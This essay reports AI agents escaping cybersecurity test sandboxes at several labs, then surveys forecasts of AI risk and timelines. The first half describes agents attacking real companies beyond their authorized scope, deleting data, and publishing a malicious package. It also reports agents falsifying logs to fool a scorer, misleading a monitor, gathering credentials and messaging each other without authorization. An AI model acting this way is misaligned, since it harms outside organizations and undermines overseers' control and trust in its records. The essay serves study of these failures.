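OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three break-ins. Neither Anthropic nor the two affected organizations it could reach had known about them. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, among runs the first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

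In all four cases, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had no way to abort its task | Broke into outside systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had the same name as the fictional target | Took data from the company and deleted records, although it recognized that the company was real |
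| Claude Mythos 5 | It tried to reach its target through a public software repository | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | The practice machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it realized the company was real |

The security firm Irregular had built all four of these tests, and it was also involved when models from Meta and Google got out of their test environments. Meta confirmed on August 5 that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems during a hacking test. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular that gave the model internet access, as Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish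 a full account.

According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), Google's Gemini got onto the open web in May during a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular and broke into three companies' servers, reportedly without taking any information. Google confirmed this in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it.

One contractor was involved in all these cases, so they may come from a single repeated mistake and are weaker evidence about testing across the industry than three unrelated failures would be. They are better evidence about the models, because three companies trained their models separately and each had a model that attacked real systems once the connection was open.

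### LeCun's explanation

In the interview that *Fortune* published on October 1, LeCun told Forlini, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable", and said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint that week. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

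LeCun is right that better isolation would have prevented most of these break-ins. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. OpenAI's case is less simple. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's agents, which got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) had called the test environment "highly isolated". But OpenAI designed the tests badly by connecting thousands of hacking agents to one shared service, and it restarted them without understanding the earlier warning signs.

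His claim that the agents did what people asked is wrong for OpenAI's agents. Their instructions allowed only the use of the intended weakness, and many knew that Hugging Face was off limits. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and the agents almost never considered alerting a human.

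The claim fits Anthropic's cases better, because those prompts named no forbidden targets. It doesn't fit a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so no sandbox had leaked when the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

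LeCun's explanation also weakens his 2019 argument that designers would not leave out the brakes. A sandbox is such a brake, and by his own account some of the world's richest AI companies built theirs horribly. He could reply that engineering improves through failures like these, as it did with early jetliners. The damage was limited, investigators could read the agents' records, and the companies have since tightened their tests. This reply is reasonable for failures of this size, although OpenAI's first repair kept the agents apart for only about a day.

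### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as what the model believed. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it had relied too heavily on Claude's own statements.

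The most worrying case was Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet was fake. It later looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account, a step few human testers would have thought was still part of an exercise.

Anthropic's researchers showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79 percent of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1 percent of its actions. The model could evidently recognize the signs of a real system, but it interpreted them differently once it had a plan.

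The researchers then replayed the moment when the model committed to the package, with different evidence in front of it. When there were stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. Only a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 percent of replays.

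A reminder to stay within the limits of the task worked 90 percent of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 percent of the time if the model had taken three more steps since. This is a problem for anyone who relies on instructions to control an agent that works for many hours.

Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had acted recklessly by continuing when doing so could cause harm. It found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

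The internal research model stopped by itself, but when researchers replayed the run from the point where it recognized a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had an even chance of having stopped within about 120 actions. If a model that continues once is likely to continue again, it might never have stopped.

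When researchers changed the instructions slightly to tell this model that it could end a broken test without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. This supports LeCun's point about bad design, because a better-written test would probably have prevented the break-in. It also shows how far the model would go without permission to give up.

### How far the agents hid what they did

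Anthropic's finding of no concealment deserves some caution because the company was judging its own models and had examined the fourth case only briefly. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. When researchers interrupted Mythos 5 to ask whether it might be causing real harm, it acknowledged that possibility 13 percent of the time, but 27 percent of the time if they said its answer was a private note the operators would not read. Its reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which accepted that the surroundings were simulated, so a model can mislead a monitor without trying to hide anything.

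OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records. At least 20 percent of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied were interested in tampering with the logs of their actions, and about 7 percent of the logs contained faked results. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to convince the automated scorer that they had earned their flags honestly. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But people depend on the same logs to find out what an agent did, so a method for fooling the scorer could also fool people.

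The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it lied to them.

### What the break-ins can and cannot settle

The break-ins show that agents sometimes go beyond what they have permission to do and that the tests at several leading companies were not secure. It is harder to say how often agents overstep. Anthropic's first search found six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but in most of the other runs Claude may have had no reason to leave the exercise. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 case, that model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time.

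Outside experts saw no sign of machines developing a will of their own, according to Kagi News (2026), which summarized a Reuters report from the week of OpenAI's "AGI era" announcement. One of them, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, worried that autonomous systems could find unexpected ways to pursue the goals people assign them.

That seems the best description of what happened, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because Russell's coffee robot had no will of its own either. OpenAI's agents behaved much as instrumental convergence predicts. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak found that 66 were interested in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gather access that might be useful to the group.

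But the agents did not put survival first. Agents near the end of their computing budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One told another to go ahead with such an experiment if it would accept "permadeath". Self-preservation is a useful subgoal only when staying in operation helps an agent reach its goal, and some of these agents decided that it didn't. LeCun can fairly cite this against the idea that capable machines automatically acquire a survival instinct.

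The incidents also can't show whether a stronger system would escape human control. For most of the time, nobody was trying to stop the agents, and after Hugging Face locked them out, some just waited for their stolen credentials to work again. This is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do if people were watching it closely. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

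### What the models learned in training

Training may partly explain OpenAI's case. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to its research model. Training reinforced this cheating, and OpenAI thinks that may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the hacking tests. Agents also increasingly sent each other unauthorized messages during such a run.

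Anthropic found no single cause for its models' biased reasoning. The behavior was less common in its newer models, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it. LeCun's explanation leaves out training. Isolating an agent limits the damage it can do but does not make it less inclined to cheat.

### Fears inside the companies

Forlini cites a September *Financial Times* report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counseling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress, because they feared their work could cause serious harm. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a widely shared post that employees there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

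The companies take the danger seriously too. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said it would pace its models' capabilities when safety required it. Anthropic supports a coordinated, verifiable way to pace development of the most advanced AI. An unreleased research model at each company broke into outside systems, so keeping a model from customers is not enough to make it safe.

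LeCun dismissed such fears in his *Fortune* interview. He said people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about dangers from AI. He said its followers inside the labs suffer from "paranoia". Some employees may well be too frightened to judge the risk calmly, but their motives don't affect what is in the transcripts. Outsiders can read the one Anthropic published from the Mythos 5 case and argue about it.

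### What would count against each view

LeCun's explanation would fail if agents kept breaking out of sandboxes that independent security experts had designed and checked, or if they often attacked outside systems after being given clear limits and an easy way to give up. The case at the UK institute already counts against it somewhat, though that was a hacking test with the usual safeguards turned off.

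Anthropic's view that the models themselves were at fault would look weaker if clear instructions alone stopped the behavior in long runs, because most of the fault would then lie in the prompts. METR could also find that a model had deliberately hidden something, which would make Anthropic's assessment too mild. The experts who see no independent will in the agents would have to reconsider if an agent kept gathering access after determining that its task was complete, or resisted a shutdown that didn't affect the task.

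The view of people who expect a takeover is harder to test, since they think a system might behave well until it is strong enough to win. They should still expect more capable models to be harder to keep within limits. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 case, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. This is some evidence for LeCun's expectation that engineers will correct such faults as they appear. But the newer models always wrote first that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. A better test would use the companies' strongest unreleased models and give them good reason to believe the targets are real.

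## What surveys and forecasts show about the disagreement

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would destroy humanity. They spent two months looking for evidence that would change each other's minds. By the end, each side could state the other's arguments accurately, but they disagreed almost as much as before.

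### Two months of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the Institute published in 2024. The project followed a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting events, mostly in world politics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

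The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction below 1 percent. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. The groups were small and hand-picked, so their medians describe the views of two camps, not of any profession.

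Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A machine takeover that left billions of people alive and fairly prosperous would not count.

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
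| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

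Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4's release, so the debate explained little of even this small convergence.

The skeptics spent a long time on the arguments for worrying, so it now looks unlikely that superforecasters simply didn't know them, as some readers of the 2022 results had suspected. However, the Institute chose people with firm views, who may be harder to persuade than most.

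### Where in the future they disagree

The two groups expected AI to have similar abilities this century, but disagreed about whether those abilities would soon give machines control over what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction between capability and power. Many skeptics also thought that killing everyone would be very difficult, even for a hostile AI.

Expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues found that answering even one of the best questions that could be settled by 2030 would probably close only about 5 percent of it. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years nearly matched. Most of their disagreement therefore concerns the decades between 2030 and 2100.

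The thousand-year question also covered more outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being, which may partly explain why the answers were closer. The longer period was probably the main reason, because the groups still gave 1 and 32 percent when asked about most of humanity dying by 2100.

The two groups reached these numbers from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that humans, as a more intelligent species, had wiped out many large mammals.

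### What would change their minds

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers might change someone's estimate of the risk, and made forecasts on the most promising ones. A crux is useful if its answer would affect the person's estimate and either answer is reasonably likely.

For both the skeptics and the concerned participants, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds by 2030. If the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction at 5 percent or more, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. If at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 6 percent, but the median skeptic's would not change. Trusting people whose reasoning one respects can be sensible,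 but it makes the dispute hard for outsiders to settle.

The question most likely to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Take a typical pair, a skeptic at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant at 22.9 percent:

- If an evaluator reached that conclusion, they would move to 0.22 and 30.5 percent, and the gap would *grow* from 22.7 to 30.3 points.
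- If none did, they would move to 0.196 and 19.4 percent, and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points.

Their combined forecasts imply a 22 percent chance of the first result. The expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, only one point less than before. The expected gap shrinks because the worried person would become less worried if nothing happens, while this skeptic would barely react to bad news. The median skeptic would react more, going from 0.1 to 1 percent, but gave the bad news only a 1 percent chance.

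Events since then have not brought the groups' main cruxes any closer to a reassuring answer. In September 2026, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers, saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." He does not sound close to halving his estimate, although three of the other four researchers could still halve theirs.

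The agents that attacked Hugging Face acquired credentials and access to computers, which is part of what the METR question requires. But the investigators did not establish that they could copy themselves and keep running while people tried to stop them. It is also unclear how much an AI would have to do to meet the requirement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether it would only have to start new copies when someone shut one down, or would have to break into secured computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers. So a skeptic and a worried person could easily interpret the same evaluation differently.

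### How the wording changes the date

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and theirs gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

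Taken literally, the 69-year gap makes no sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues say the later milestone also requires economic deployment, but the survey's instructions were to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

The more likely explanation is that respondents pictured different things when answering the two questions. "Every task" may have suggested a single very capable machine, while "every occupation" may have made them think of particular jobs and why each would be hard to automate. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents also had to name one they expected to be among the last that machines could take over, which may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases.

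The form of a question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance of a milestone would reach 50 percent, and others for the chance by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes can shift the date for a single milestone by 10 to 15 years. The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved by a similar amount between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047.

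Survey results can also change because different people were asked, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out. The 2023 survey had about four times as many participants as the one before, from six venues instead of two. Following the same people avoids this problem, but their forecasts don't always move in one direction. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

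For its June 2026 report, the Institute used a more exact definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
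- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

The words "assuming this happens" are easily left out of headlines. The experts' medians are an 80 percent chance that the condition holds and a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 if it does. If we multiply them, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, which would be around 2057.

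The forecasts also depend on what the panel will *agree* on, and people might take years to recognize AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after readers objected that it had treated predictions of the panel's later verdict as predictions of AI progress, according to the discussion under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, provide an older comparison.

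| Survey | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Does most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century |
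| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if this century |

Most of these dates are close together, although the milestones are very different. The 2026 panel expected AI to outdo excellent professionals at about the time Müller and Bostrom's respondents had expected it to match typical ones. A similar date for a harder goal is a more optimistic forecast, which may reflect real progress. But people may also tend to answer "a few decades from now" without thinking much about the exact definition.

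Some forecasters avoid this by choosing a narrower milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, discusses an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that point long before AI could do the work of every lawyer and accountant.

### What LeCun, Hassabis, Amodei and Altman predict

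Company leaders usually predict much earlier dates than those in the surveys, but they are often talking about different things. The January statements below come from Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026), and the February ones from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026).

| Person | Reported in 2026 | Prediction | Definition or milestone |
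|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | January | AGI in "five to 10 years" | All human cognitive abilities, including the highest levels of creativity |
| Dario Amodei | January | AI does all software developers' work within a year, and "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two | Particular kinds of work, not AGI |
| Sam Altman | January | The world is already starting to move past AGI | Human-level AI, without an exact test |
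| Sam Altman | February | Early superintelligence within a few years | Superintelligence, without an exact test |
| Yann LeCun | January | Language models will never reach humanlike intelligence | Includes predicting the effects of actions in the real world |
| Yann LeCun | February | Superintelligence "Possibly not in mine", meaning his lifetime | Superintelligence, without an exact test |

LeCun's February remark is less extreme than it sounds. He was 65, so he might well not live to see superintelligence even if it arrived in 2050, which is also the experts' median date for AGI, a lower threshold. His "possibly" also allows for an earlier date.

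Hassabis and LeCun agree more about what AI lacks than their forecast dates for AGI suggest. Hassabis thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and he listed long-term memory and planning among the gaps, both of which LeCun also finds missing. Hassabis also requires AGI to be creative, which is one reason even proofs of famous conjectures would not convince him that AI had reached it. He considers it much harder for AI to come up with an important conjecture than to prove one.

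Amodei's prediction about software is the easiest to check, because its deadline is January 2027. That date is probably too early, since Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's own research and development work in August.

### How likely AI researchers think extinction is

AI Impacts also asked about extinction in its 2023 survey. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered a version of the question about the chance that advances in AI would one day wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

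Another group of respondents answered a narrower question about the chance of the same outcome happening because people fail to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, double the median for the broader question. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the gap evidently came from the wording or from chance differences between the groups. Both questions also covered "disempowerment" as well as extinction, so someone who expects machines to take over but keep people alive could give a high number.

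About 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in the survey. If those who worry about AI were more willing to answer, the true median is lower. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that people have underestimated how robust its methods are. But the choice of respondents can matter a great deal. When organizers asked the audience of a public Harvard event on AI risk a similar question before it began, the mean answer was 50.5 percent.

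In the newest survey, which is about policy, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026). Researchers can hold this position without considering extinction likely. One of the Institute's skeptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and a person with that view could reasonably want to slow down.

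Estimates by well-known individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at below 0.01 percent, Hinton at 10 to 20, Amodei at 10 to 25 and Yudkowsky above 95, and warns that people define "doom" differently. Christiano's 46 percent on that list, for example, is the chance he gave in 2023 that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but he put the chance that most people would die in that time at 20 percent. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving is more explicit about the outcome he means, and in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent.

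Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. She discusses a post in which Anthropic's head of alignment science put the risk at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". Shendruk is right that this figure, unlike the death rate from a disease, can't be calculated from past cases. Details of such estimates are also easily lost, and her article later changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

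People can express how worried they are more precisely with a number than with a word like "possible", and their estimates show that serious concern is common among people who build AI. But the estimates can't show that 5 percent is closer to the truth than 0.01 or 50 percent. Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions that people could check within two years, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

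Waiting won't do much to settle the disagreement either. Suppose one person thinks the risk by 2100 is 20 percent, with 2 percentage points of it before 2030, and another thinks there is practically no risk. The first gives humanity a 98 percent chance of reaching 2030 safely, and the second gives it almost 100 percent. If humanity does reach 2030 safely, both will have predicted it about equally well.

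### Who has been right about the pace

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that progress those leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

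Todd also checked his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's AI solved one of those, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median estimate.

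Not all forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers another group, whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, close to the actual result of 40.7 percent. Their forecasts were also fairly close on two other tests, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on total employment or economic growth. Forecasters made their largest errors about what AI can do, especially in mathematics, rather than how quickly it would change the economy.

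The superforecasters' poor record is a reason to trust their other AI forecasts less. In the 2022 tournament, they expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Models reached that standard in 2025. Skill at predicting elections and wars evidently doesn't carry over fully to a technology improving this fast.

But the people who worried about catastrophe were not always better at predicting progress. In the Institute's 2023 project, the median concerned participant gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030, while the median skeptic gave 20 percent. More importantly, neither group thought that solving such problems would change the risk of catastrophe much. The concerned group's median estimate of that risk would be 20 percent if AI solved them and about 24 percent if it did not.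 The skeptics' median would be 0.12 percent if AI solved them and 0.10 percent if it did not.

How dangerous AI is depends on whether capable systems have harmful goals and whether people can control them, so fast progress alone doesn't settle the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did, but 70 percent of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58 percent of experts.

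Some of the skeptics thought 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to kill everyone, and LeCun expects gradual progress to let engineers fix mistakes as they appear. Both arguments rely on having plenty of time, so the forecasting record weakens them. The record bears much less on LeCun's other main argument, that competent designers can build in safeguards that work.
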